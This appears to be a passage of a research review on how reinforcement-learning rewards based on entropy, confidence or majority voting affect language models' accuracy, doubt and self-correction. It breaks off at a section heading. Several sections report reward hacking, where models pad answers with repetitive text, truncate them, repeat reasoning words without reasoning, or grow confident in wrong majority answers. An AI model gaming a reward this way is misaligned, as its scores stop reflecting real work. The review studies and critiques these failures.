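R is accuracy on test problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. If a is 20 and b is 60 (invented values), accuracy is 27 percent at an entropy of 0.5 and 37.9 percent at 0.1. Accuracy on this curve reaches its maximum of b − a, or 40 percent, at zero entropy. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

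They describe the model as trading entropy for performance. But shifting probability toward answers that tend to be right raises accuracy and lowers entropy at the same time, so the fit alone doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain or that running out of it causes the plateau.

One experiment by Cui and colleagues does not fit their curve, on which higher entropy always means lower accuracy. Their method KL-Cov picks out the few tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage, and penalizes changes to their probabilities. After entropy had leveled off under plain GRPO, it was more than ten times higher under KL-Cov, and accuracy was higher too. The curve therefore describes one way of training rather than a fixed tradeoff between entropy and accuracy. They also caution that the pattern may not be universal, since other researchers saw different ones with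 other models and data.

The tokens KL-Cov protects must be mostly improbable ones in wrong answers. In the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the top 0.02 percent of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. Likely tokens in right answers can hardly reach such values, because a log-probability cannot exceed zero and the average is already close to zero. A rare "wait" in a wrong answer could, so KL-Cov would reduce the penalty on it. Whether this preserved useful doubt is unknown, because the experiment tracked only accuracy, entropy and answer length.

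Other researchers attribute the collapse to correct answers instead. Jin and colleagues identify tokens with positive advantages as the main cause. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it more narrowly to tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high probability. When its developers excluded these tokens from training, entropy rose in all three models they tried, while it fell in the ordinary runs. These explanations are compatible, because many small updates toward likely tokens and a few large updates away from rare ones both concentrate the probabilities.

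*What Broke & Why* describes a feedback loop in which training on successes narrows what the model tries, so it finds fewer new successes, and training on those narrows its attempts further. This is a kind of premature commitment that happens over the course of training instead of within one answer.

### Better at one attempt, worse at hundreds

Yue and colleagues tested whether such training makes a model lose solutions it could once find. They compared base models with versions rewarded for correct answers, using pass@k with k in the hundreds. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

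A small example shows how both can happen at once. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 percent of the time, and the trained model solves the first 90 percent of the time and the second 0.01 percent of the time. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45 percent and the base model 2 percent. With 128 attempts, the base model has a 92 percent chance of solving each problem at least once. The trained model is almost certain to solve the first but has only a 1 percent chance of solving the second, for an average of about 51 percent.

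Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so luck explains little of the result on these problems.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the loss. In its simplified model of training, the probability of each rewarded solution grows in proportion to its original value. This would leave the relative shares of correct solutions unchanged if all of them were rewarded, but a solution can earn a reward only if the model produces it. In a group of eight rollouts, a solution with a probability of 30 percent appears at least once 94 percent of the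 time, while one with a probability of 1 percent appears less than 8 percent of the time. Training therefore reinforces the common solution in nearly every group, at the expense of the rare one.

Yue and colleagues tested how much of this loss is due to lower entropy by raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens all its token probabilities, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so they conclude that lower entropy contributes to the loss but doesn't fully explain it. Raising the temperature is an imprecise way to restore entropy, though, because it also adds randomness in the middle of words and equations. It also cannot bring back a method whose probability has fallen to almost nothing.

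Researchers dispute whether trained models remain within the limits of their base models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that presenting the training problems in a suitable order can take a model beyond its base. Cheng and colleagues found that GRPO lowered the pass@256 of the general model Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME from 66.7 to 46.7 percent, but raised that of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 70.0 to 83.3 percent. Yue and colleagues found that another team's trained version of the same mathematics model eventually fell behind its base. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the 13-point gain amounts to four problems, and I do not expect either pattern to hold for every training recipe and model.

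A fall in pass@k is a sign of premature commitment but weak evidence about self-correction. Each attempt starts from scratch, so a model could use the right method in one attempt out of a hundred and still never correct a mistake in the other ninety-nine.

### Where the uncertainty sits

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the model gave one token nearly all the probability. A fifth had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a 60 to 40 choice between two tokens. The highest-entropy tokens tended to be words that can change the direction of the reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "thus". The lowest-entropy tokens mostly completed words, code or mathematical expressions.

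Cheng and colleagues found that sentences written by Qwen2.5-7B had higher average entropy when they contained words like "verify" or "check". In Kim and colleagues' DeepSeek model, words expressing doubt had an average entropy of 1.34, about three and a half times the overall average.

These correlations show that models' next-word predictions tend to be uncertain when they express doubt or check their reasoning, but not that the uncertainty causes the checking or that the checking finds errors. Entropy may be high at such points because the model sometimes checks and sometimes carries on. If training made it check every time, entropy there would fall while checking increased.

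Wang and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature separately for uncertain and near-certain tokens, without changing the model. Lowering it for the uncertain tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it for the others. Raising it for the uncertain tokens worked far better than raising it for the others, which could turn the text into nonsense. This is causal evidence that randomness at the uncertain tokens helps. But those tokens include "suppose" and "thus" as well as "wait", so the benefit could come from choosing a better method at the outset rather than from correcting a mistake.

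### Why a uniform entropy bonus often fails

An entropy bonus might help if a model loses alternatives as its entropy falls. Cui and colleagues tested four coefficients for the bonus. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely affected entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than in the other runs. A KL penalty toward the starting model also stabilized entropy, but it reduced accuracy.

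Cheng and colleagues had more mixed results. When they added an entropy bonus to GRPO, entropy rose and then spiked after about 1,500 steps, a sign of unstable training. The bonus raised accuracy from 11.9 to 16.0 percent on the 2024 AIME and from 55.3 to 57.4 percent on MATH500, but lowered it from 10.7 to 9.3 percent on the 2025 AIME and from 55.6 to 54.3 percent on AMC problems.

The distribution of entropy suggests that this happens because a uniform bonus acts at every token and most strongly raises the probability of the least likely options, nearly all of which are nonsense in a language model. If the bonus gives wrong symbols or broken words a combined probability of 0.1 percent at each position, the chance of at least one such error over 5,000 tokens is more than 99 percent. Classical reinforcement learning usually has far fewer actions to choose from, and each of them makes some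 sense. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also attributes the problem to the huge vocabulary and the length of the reasoning, and restricts the bonus to selected tokens.

The effect also depends on the task. Gai and colleagues tested a bonus and a penalty based on how probable a whole answer was under the starting model. The bonus improved results on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, but hurt them on MATH500. The penalty did the reverse. They attribute this to the number of different correct solutions per problem, since variety helps the model find one when there are many but mostly produces more wrong answers when there are few.

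This result counts against any general claim that penalizing uncertainty harms reasoning. Still, better accuracy on MATH500 doesn't rule out a loss of self-correction.

### Steering entropy selectively

A more targeted approach is to loosen the clipping limit on increases in a token's probability. GRPO usually stops reinforcing a token once its probability reaches 1.2 times what it was when the model generated the rollouts. DAPO, a widely used variant, raises this limit to 1.28. A token with a probability of 90 percent can't reach either limit, so the change mainly helps rare tokens. If the probability of "wait" starts at 0.1 percent and rises to the limit in each of ten rounds, it ends at 0.6 percent with the stricter limit and 1.2 percent with the looser one.

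The looser limit keeps entropy much higher. After 2,000 steps, Cheng and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.34 with it and 0.03 without it. Its effect on accuracy is less clear. In Cui and colleagues' tests, it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 45.8 to 47.2 percent. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 21.8 to 35.6, but its score on MATH500 fell from 84.2 to 77.2. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 0.2 points on average.

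Wang and colleagues kept DAPO's clipping and trained only on the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. This worked better than training on all tokens for the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and made little difference at 8 billion. Training only on the other 80 percent, which they tried with the smallest model, substantially reduced performance. The models therefore seem to learn from right answers mostly through their choices at high-entropy tokens. Training may still have reduced the uncertainty at these tokens, since reinforcing one choice makes the others less likely.

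Cheng and colleagues add to each token's advantage a term that grows with the token's entropy, up to half the size of the original advantage. An uncertain token's advantage can therefore rise from 1 to 1.5 in a correct answer, and from −1 to −0.5 in a wrong one. This makes the model learn more from successful choices it made under uncertainty, without rewarding uncertainty itself as an ordinary entropy bonus does.

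As a result, entropy after 2,000 steps was 0.17, half that of the comparison run, yet the model wrote more sentences that mentioned checking. It had become more certain about when to check. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) objects that giving uncertain tokens more weight magnifies changes in entropy and often fails to prevent collapse. This criticism is fair if the aim is to preserve entropy, but the fall in entropy is not in itself a failure if the aim is to preserve checking.

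A model can also easily appear to check its work without doing so. Cheng and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers rewarded a model for using words typical of reasoning. The model learned to repeat the words without doing the reasoning.

Gai and colleagues' method, differential smoothing, gives right answers a larger reward the less probable they are, and adds the opposite term to wrong answers. In their view, variety among wrong answers has no value in itself, so only right answers need protection. They report better pass@1 and pass@k on every dataset and model they tested, with gains of up to 6.7 percent. But a wrong answer can contain a good correction that came too late or a sensible doubt that the model didn't follow up, and the method doesn't protect these.

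Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, protect uncertain tokens in wrong answers as well. Their method, EAPO, scales each token's entropy to between 0 and 1 and uses it to set a weight that multiplies the token's advantage. Uncertain tokens get more weight than confident ones in right answers and less in wrong answers. If the strength setting is 1 and half of an answer's tokens are at each entropy extreme, an uncertain token has a weight of 1.46 in a right answer and 0.54 in a wrong one, and these weights are swapped for a confident token. A rare "wait" in a failed answer would then receive only about half the usual penalty, while the confident steps around it would receive more than usual.

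*ETR*, the method that rewards a trend in entropy, pushes the other way. It allows uncertainty early on but wants it to fall as the reasoning proceeds. Its developers reject a uniform entropy penalty because uncertain steps often contain self-reflection, which such a penalty might discourage altogether. For each reasoning step t, *ETR* computes

$$S_t = 0.9\,S_{t-1} + (H_{t-1} - H_t)$$

and adds up all the values of S, starting from zero. Consider a trace whose entropy falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It scores 1.85. If the model has second thoughts at the third step, so that the sequence is 1.0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 1.31, although both traces end equally sure. The reward thus tolerates a return to uncertainty but charges for it, even if the doubt led to the right answer.

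Training with this reward improved the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 9.9 percent across four benchmarks and cut the length of its reasoning by 67 percent. This would be strong evidence that a model can do without much of its hesitation, except that the starting score looks low. *ETR* reports 43.3 percent on the 2024 AIME for the model before this training, whereas Kim and colleagues measured 54.8 percent when they allowed it 38,912 tokens. Some of the improvement could come from answers that now finish within a token limit, or from chance, given the small number of problems.

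The formula doesn't fully explain the shorter reasoning either. Once S is positive, further steps at constant entropy still add to the total. In the first example, three such steps would double the score.

### How close these experiments come to measuring correction

Most of these experiments measured whether the final answer was right. The baselines in this table are GRPO or, for Wang and colleagues, DAPO.

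| Source | Method | Model | Accuracy on the 2024 AIME | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | KL-Cov | Qwen2.5-32B | 21.8 → 36.8 | Answer length |
| Wang and colleagues | Training on uncertain tokens only | Qwen3-32B-Base | 55.8 → 63.5 | Answer length |
| Cheng and colleagues | Entropy added to the advantage | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 → 12.6 | Pass@k, sentences about checking |
| Yeo and colleagues | EAPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 15.4 → 24.1 | Pass@k, variety of strategies |

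Some of the accuracy gains are large, but they don't show that models corrected more of their mistakes, because a model can also gain accuracy by choosing better methods or making fewer mistakes. Longer answers have more room for corrections, but their length doesn't show that any occurred. Gains were also smaller in models that already reasoned well. For example, EAPO raised the score of Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained to reason, from 70.6 to 73.5 percent.

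Cheng and colleagues present one pair of answers in which the model trained with an entropy term appears to change course. The task is to find a list of whole numbers with a given sum, mode and median. The model trained with plain GRPO settles on a list that breaks the conditions and gives a wrong answer after 725 tokens. The entropy-trained model tries lists of five, six, seven and eight numbers, then returns to six with a different strategy and finds the right list after 3,023 tokens. Backtracking led to the correct answer here, but this is a single example that the researchers selected.

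Yeo and colleagues come closest to a systematic test of recovery. They took right and wrong answers by two Qwen3 base models to 20 moderately difficult problems per model. In each answer, they located stretches of 32 tokens with high and with low entropy, at similar points in the text. They then cut the answer just before each stretch and had the model continue it 64 times. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the continuations were right this often:

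| Original answer | Cut before a confident stretch | Cut before an uncertain stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Wrong | 3.2% | 15.9% |

After a wrong answer, the model was thus about five times as likely to reach a correct one if it resumed from an uncertain point rather than a confident one, where it nearly always failed again. For the smaller model, the figures were 7.0 and 16.3 percent. If an uncertainty penalty made the uncertain points in wrong answers more like the confident ones, the model would probably recover less often. When the original answer was right, however, the model was less likely to succeed again from uncertain points, so reducing uncertainty there could make correct solutions more reliable.

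The test does not establish that uncertainty caused the recoveries. Uncertain stretches may simply come before the decisive mistake and confident ones after it, when the model is carrying out a bad plan. Some of the recoveries may therefore not be corrections, because the text before the cut may not yet contain an error.

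## Training that rewards the model's own confidence

Confidence rewards don't require known correct answers. The model answers a question several times, and training reinforces the answers it was most confident in, whether or not they are right. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states the underlying assumption that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident. If that holds, developers can train on any question they can write down, including ones that nobody has solved. But the reward alone can't show whether the assumption has failed, because it can keep rising while the answers get worse.

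### Turning confidence into a reward

Write π_t for the model's probabilities at position t, y_t for the token it wrote there, and T for the number of tokens in the rollout. The token-entropy reward is the average entropy with a minus sign:

$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(\pi_t)$$

The trajectory reward looks only at the tokens that the model actually wrote:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi_t(y_t)$$

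Agarwal and colleagues do not divide by T in either formula, which matters a great deal. A third version uses the probability of the whole rollout, which is the product of all the π_t(y_t).

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use self-certainty, the distance between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution U over all V tokens in the vocabulary:

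$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,\pi_t), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,\pi) = -\ln V - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} \ln \pi(v)$$

Self-certainty resembles negative entropy, but the two can rank distributions differently. In a toy vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent give an entropy of 0.17 (in natural logarithms) and a self-certainty of 2.1. Probabilities of 50, 49.8, 0.1 and 0.1 percent give four times the entropy, yet a higher self-certainty of 2.4. Rewarding self-certainty mostly teaches the model to rule out bad tokens, so it does little to discourage a close choice between "so" and "wait".

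Majority voting ignores token probabilities and gives a reward of 1 to every rollout that ends in the group's most common answer. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a graded version, in which the reward is the share of rollouts with the same answer. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) extends this to answers that agree in meaning but not in wording. It warns that a model could exploit such a reward by settling on confident wrong answers without careful reasoning. To reduce the risk, the paper's method filters out low-entropy answers.

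None of these formulas has a term for doubt, so their effect on it depends on how training uses them. Zhang and colleagues argue in *No Free Lunch* that the token-entropy, trajectory and self-certainty rewards all lower policy entropy, at least in a simplified model. For token entropy and self-certainty, they assume that training adjusts the probabilities inside the reward, but GRPO treats the reward as a fixed number for each finished rollout, as with PEAR. The steady fall in entropy in their experiments must therefore have come from GRPO favoring rollouts that lead into predictable text.

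This has an awkward consequence for self-correction. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model has written 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.30 and can now stop, repeat its calculation or try a new approach:

| Continuation | Average entropy | Summed entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0.30 | 300 |
| 200 tokens repeating the calculation, at 0.10 each | 0.27 | 320 |
| 200 tokens on a new approach, at 0.50 each | 0.33 | 400 |

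The averaged reward scores an empty check highest, then no check, then a real change of course. The summed reward scores stopping at once highest. Both give the lowest score to the continuation most likely to repair a mistake. The trajectory reward also directly penalizes improbable words. A "wait" with a probability of 5 percent contributes −3.0 to the sum, while the alternative, at 95 percent, contributes only −0.05.

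### Early gains

The first results were nevertheless impressive. Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 math problems without answers. With the summed token-entropy reward, its average over five benchmarks rose from 24.9 to 42.9 percent, compared with 42.1 percent for GRPO with an answer key. On the hardest benchmark, the 2024 AIME, GRPO scored higher, at 21.1 percent to 18.9. On programming problems, where majority voting isn't practical, a related model improved from 22.3 to 27.0 percent, again slightly ahead of GRPO.

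Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded five Qwen and Mistral models for low average token entropy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76.2 to 82.3 percent on MATH500 and from 11.0 to 27.0 percent on the 2024 AIME. They trained on the test questions, without the answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K, which covers grade-school math. Rewarding self-certainty also helped at first. Zhang and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-3B, and after twenty steps accuracy had risen from 64.9 to 77.8 percent on GSM8K and from 52.4 to 58.3 percent on MATH500. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports that rewarding agreement in meaning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 33.7 to 51.6 percent on mathematics benchmarks.

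Such training needs very little data. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and programming from about ten steps on a single unlabeled problem. The researchers pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on decontaminated data to rule out that it had already seen the test questions. Ten steps on one problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so the training must have made existing abilities easier to use.

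Lowering entropy helps a little even without training. Agarwal and colleagues reduced the entropy of each next-token choice while the model was answering, without changing its parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's average score rose from 44.2 to 46.4 percent.

But the gains depend heavily on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the token-entropy reward raised the five-benchmark average from 19.6 to 19.9 percent, while training with an answer key raised it to 25.6. The token-entropy reward also barely changed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on a test of predicting a particular person's values, which went from 65.9 to 66.0 percent. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method needs an already capable model whose confidence tracks correctness. They also used a validation set to decide when to stop training, so their scores don't show what happens if training continues.

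Training a model to be more confident is safer when the examples have already been checked. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) shows that, in supervised training on verified solutions, an entropy penalty approximates an objective under which the model provably learns to satisfy the verifier, while under the standard objective it provably doesn't. This result supports raising a model's confidence in answers known to be right, but not in whatever answers it already assigns high probability.

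### Better formatting and fewer unfinished answers

A model can gain points without reasoning better if it learns to put its answer where the grading program looks for it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored zero on GSM8K, which is hardly a measure of its arithmetic. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore trained the same models with a reward for correct formatting alone:

| Model and benchmark | Before | Format reward | Token-entropy reward |
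|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.5% | 56.5% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH500 | 54.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 78.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 11.0% | 13.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 65.2% | 74.9% | 82.7% |

Formatting explains nearly all of the gain in the first three rows, but not the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models' gains on harder problems, so something else improved there.

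Part of the improvement may come from models finishing their answers within the token limit. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B for the remainder when a tenth-degree polynomial is divided by x² − 1. The model found the right answer, −13x + 3, after about 2,800 tokens. It then considered writing 3 − 13x instead, rechecked the sign, returned to the format and hit the limit of 3,072 tokens without stating a final answer. After forty steps of training with the token-entropy reward, it solved the problem directly and put the answer in the required box. In this example, the training removed a lot of second-guessing that had not corrected any errors.

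Rewarding uncertainty instead of confidence can also raise scores. Tianle Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* describes an experiment in which an entropy bonus, with no reward for right answers, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH500 score by 27.4 percent. Agarwal and colleagues note that training of this kind eventually collapses. Still, if raising entropy and lowering it can both produce a large early gain, that gain probably doesn't come from having the right amount of uncertainty.

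### Fewer right answers

Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of the early gain by sorting Qwen2.5-3B's answers on MATH500 during training with self-certainty. (Their printed totals for step 40 swap right and wrong answers. The figures here come from the individual counts, which agree with the accuracy they report.)

| Training step | Right answers in any format | Right and well formatted | Badly formatted |
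|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 260 | 67 |
| 20 | 289 | 288 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

The model gained 28 points of credit in the first twenty steps without solving any more problems. Over the next twenty, it gave 28 fewer right answers. Formatting can't explain that drop, because almost every answer was already well formatted. By step 80, its accuracy was 45.4 percent, seven points lower than at the start.

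Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. In their account, training first removes excess hesitation and then removes the transitional words with which a model reconsiders its reasoning, so that it settles on its first idea. They counted 14 such words in the answers to MATH500. The table gives their frequency, followed by accuracy, for training with self-certainty:

| Trained model | Before training | After 20 steps | After 40 | After 60 | After 80 |
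|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.054; 58.7% | 0.044; 62.1% | 0.041; 57.1% | 0.038; 56.3% | 0.034; 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.053; 59.1% | 0.044; 57.1% | 0.042; 52.2% | 0.044; 51.8% | 0.044; 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.007; 52.4% | 0.004; 58.3% | 0.003; 52.6% | 0.002; 49.6% | 0.003; 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.005; 63.6% | 0.003; 62.1% | 0.003; 59.1% | 0.002; 53.4% | 0.002; 49.6% |

The words became rarer, but changes in their frequency matched changes in accuracy poorly. In Qwen3-1.7B, the largest drop in frequency came with a gain in accuracy, and a much smaller drop came with the largest loss. Almost any pattern would fit the explanation that the first drop removed useless doubt and the second removed useful doubt. Between steps 60 and 80, Qwen2.5-3B used the words slightly more often and still lost four points of accuracy. Its Instruct version lost about as much with no visible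 change in frequency, though rounding could hide a small change.

The list is also a loose measure of doubt. It includes "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", but also "let", "if", "suppose" and "recall", which appear in confident proofs too. In Qwen2.5-3B, all 14 words together had a frequency of only 0.007 before training. If that is a share of all words, a 300-word solution contained about two of them, and one may well have been "let". So this model can't have had much written self-correction to lose, yet its accuracy declined as much as that of the more hesitant models.

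The loss of checking better explains some of the Qwen3 results. On the polynomial problem, Qwen3-1.7B gave the remainder as −5x + 3 after eighty steps with the token-entropy reward. Its method was sound, but it added the x terms incorrectly. Substituting x = 1 would have exposed the mistake, since the polynomial equals −10 there and −5x + 3 equals −2. The original model had done this check. Still, the immediate cause was the addition error, and the model had answered correctly at step 40 without writing any doubts.

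The results for Qwen3-4B are more telling because they cover two length limits. Under the token-entropy reward, its accuracy on MATH500, with a limit of 3,072 tokens, rose from 59.1 to 78.8 percent by step 80. On the 2025 AIME, with a limit of 20,480 tokens, its accuracy rose from 50.0 to 61.5 percent and then fell to 30.8. One would expect this pattern if training shortened the reasoning, which helps when the limit is tight and hurts when hard problems need more tokens. But the AIME percentages are all multiples of 1/26, so the fall from the starting score amounts to five problems. With the trajectory reward, the same model ended one problem above its starting AIME score.

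### Rise and fall with five rewards

He et al. tested whether the decline was limited to a few runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems, using majority voting to determine the rewards. At first the model did as well as with an answer key. Later, agreement among its answers kept rising, but the rewards became less accurate and the test scores fell.

They tried the same with self-certainty, token entropy, trajectory log-probability and whole-answer probability. They also varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty strength and number of rollouts. Nearly all configurations eventually deteriorated. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

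The ways in which the models failed follow from the formulas:

| Reward | Failure | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty and majority voting | Slow decline | Less pressure on individual tokens |
| Whole-answer probability | Very short answers | Every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below one |
| Average token entropy and average log-probability | Repetitive text | Repeated text is easy to predict and improves the average |

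Rewarding a model for the probability of its whole answer favors brevity far more than correctness. If each token has a probability of 90 percent, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35 percent and a hundred-token answer has a probability of 0.003 percent. Rewarding low average entropy per token favors padding. A hundred tokens of reasoning with an average entropy of 0.5 receive a reward of −0.5, but adding 900 tokens of repetition at 0.01 each raises the reward to −0.06. These exploits have little to do with doubt, but a model that pads or truncates its answers also stops correcting them.

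In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues blended the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends with higher initial entropy gained more from training, so they concluded that starting entropy determines success. He and colleagues dispute this explanation. They compared base models with versions that had been trained further, and found that the base models had higher entropy but collapsed sooner. By step 200, almost all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were going to wrong answers, while more than 80 percent of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's rewards stayed correct throughout. Both findings can be true, because a base model with untidy output has more to gain from formatting early on and less reasoning ability to keep its majority answers right later. But He and colleagues do refute the idea that high entropy by itself protects a model.

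Stability also depends on the size of the training set. Training remained stable for 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, but led to reward hacking, in which the reward rises without real improvement, with 512 or more. This may help explain the strong AIME results of Prabhudesai and colleagues, who trained on 30 problems for that benchmark.

He and colleagues trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and scores on the 2024 AIME and 2023 AMC still rose. The wrong answers can't have taught the model the right mathematics, so it probably learned something that right and wrong solutions share, such as finishing and stating an answer.

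### Penalizing length instead of uncertainty

Most confidence rewards mix a preference for certainty with a preference for some length. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, separated the two. One of their rewards is simply −T/T_max, the length of the answer as a fraction of the limit, and involves neither confidence nor correctness. They compared it with summed entropy, which penalizes both length and uncertainty, and with averaged entropy, which penalizes only uncertainty. The table shows average single-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with a limit of about 4,000 tokens:

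| Model | Before | Length only | Summed entropy | Averaged entropy | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.7% | 52.7% | 52.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.0% | 63.1% | 60.7% | 55.7% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% | 44.7% | 44.4% | 44.0% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.9% | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse | 26.4% |

Rewarding shorter answers improved the Qwen models more than rewarding more confident ones, and slightly more than rewarding correct ones. Zhang, Cheng and Chu say that the reward for shorter answers forces the model to reason in concise, logical steps, but they also suspect that it simply keeps answers from being cut off.

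Their own results support the second explanation. Before training, Qwen3-8B did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which is hard to explain unless the limit was cutting it off. Doubling the limit without any training raised its pass@5 from 53.4 to 67.5 percent, more than the 65.6 percent it reached after averaged-entropy training with the shorter limit.

With a higher limit of 8,000 tokens, rewarding certainty did improve on rewarding length alone. The best reward was a measure of certainty that largely ignores very unlikely tokens and penalizes length only weakly. Qwen3-8B reached 68.9 percent with it, compared with 67.8 for length alone and 64.8 for averaged entropy. A fifth reward, which added up a positive certainty score for every token and therefore rewarded longer answers, made every model collapse.

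All the successful scores come from the checkpoint in each run that did best on validation problems, because all these methods eventually collapsed. At those checkpoints, the models showed no sign of having lost alternative solutions. With the shorter limit, pass@10 for Qwen3-8B rose from 58.3 to 73.8 percent with the length penalty and to 68.6 percent with averaged entropy. But ten attempts are too few to detect the loss of rare solutions, which Yue and colleagues found using hundreds of attempts, and some of this rise must again come from answers that were no longer cut off.

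Zhang, Cheng and Chu also tracked the entropy of individual tokens during training. Words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "suppose" formed the group with the highest entropy, and their average entropy stayed fairly level, so the rewards did not make the model choose all such words with certainty. However, this method measures only the words the model still writes, so it would miss doubt that had disappeared altogether. The same analysis suggests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not fail through overconfidence. Under the summed-entropy reward, its token entropies spread over a far wider range than in the successful runs, although the reward was supposed to reduce them.

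### Whether lost correction explains the losses

In their most detailed experiment, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, rewarding high average log-probability, and tracked the answer it gave when it always picked the most probable token. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Whether training pushed the model toward the right or wrong answer depended largely on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct.

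A model that grows more confident in the same wrong answer has committed prematurely, but over the course of training rather than within a single solution. The experiment did not record whether the model had ever expressed doubt about the answer, and the same sharpening would happen to a model that never wrote "wait" in its solutions.

The models that gained most were Qwen models with strong mathematical training and models that had been losing points to bad formatting or length limits. Zhang and colleagues tried three rewards, and with each one Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was still well above its starting score on MATH500 after eighty steps. Llama models without special training in reasoning gained almost nothing or collapsed immediately. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lost accuracy on MATH500 from the first checkpoint, but instruction-tuned models can still improve, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained more than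 formatting could explain.

Wrong majority answers, padding and extreme brevity explain most of the performance declines better than lost self-correction does. These causes are better documented, and they also account for declines in models that rarely expressed doubt before training. Lost self-correction is most plausible as the cause of Qwen3-4B's decline on the AIME, because that model often expressed doubt, the problems were hard, and it had enough tokens to work through them. Even there, nobody gave the model the same flawed solution before and after training to test whether it had become worse at fixing errors.

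## Training that rewards a steady line of reasoning

Rewarding a steady line of reasoning comes closer to penalizing self-correction than rewarding confidence does, because a model that corrects itself changes its reasoning. In June 2025, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* introduced CoVo, which tracks the answer the model favors as it reasons. *StaRPO*, from April 2026, instead tracks the model's internal representation of each step.

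### Favoring the same answer throughout

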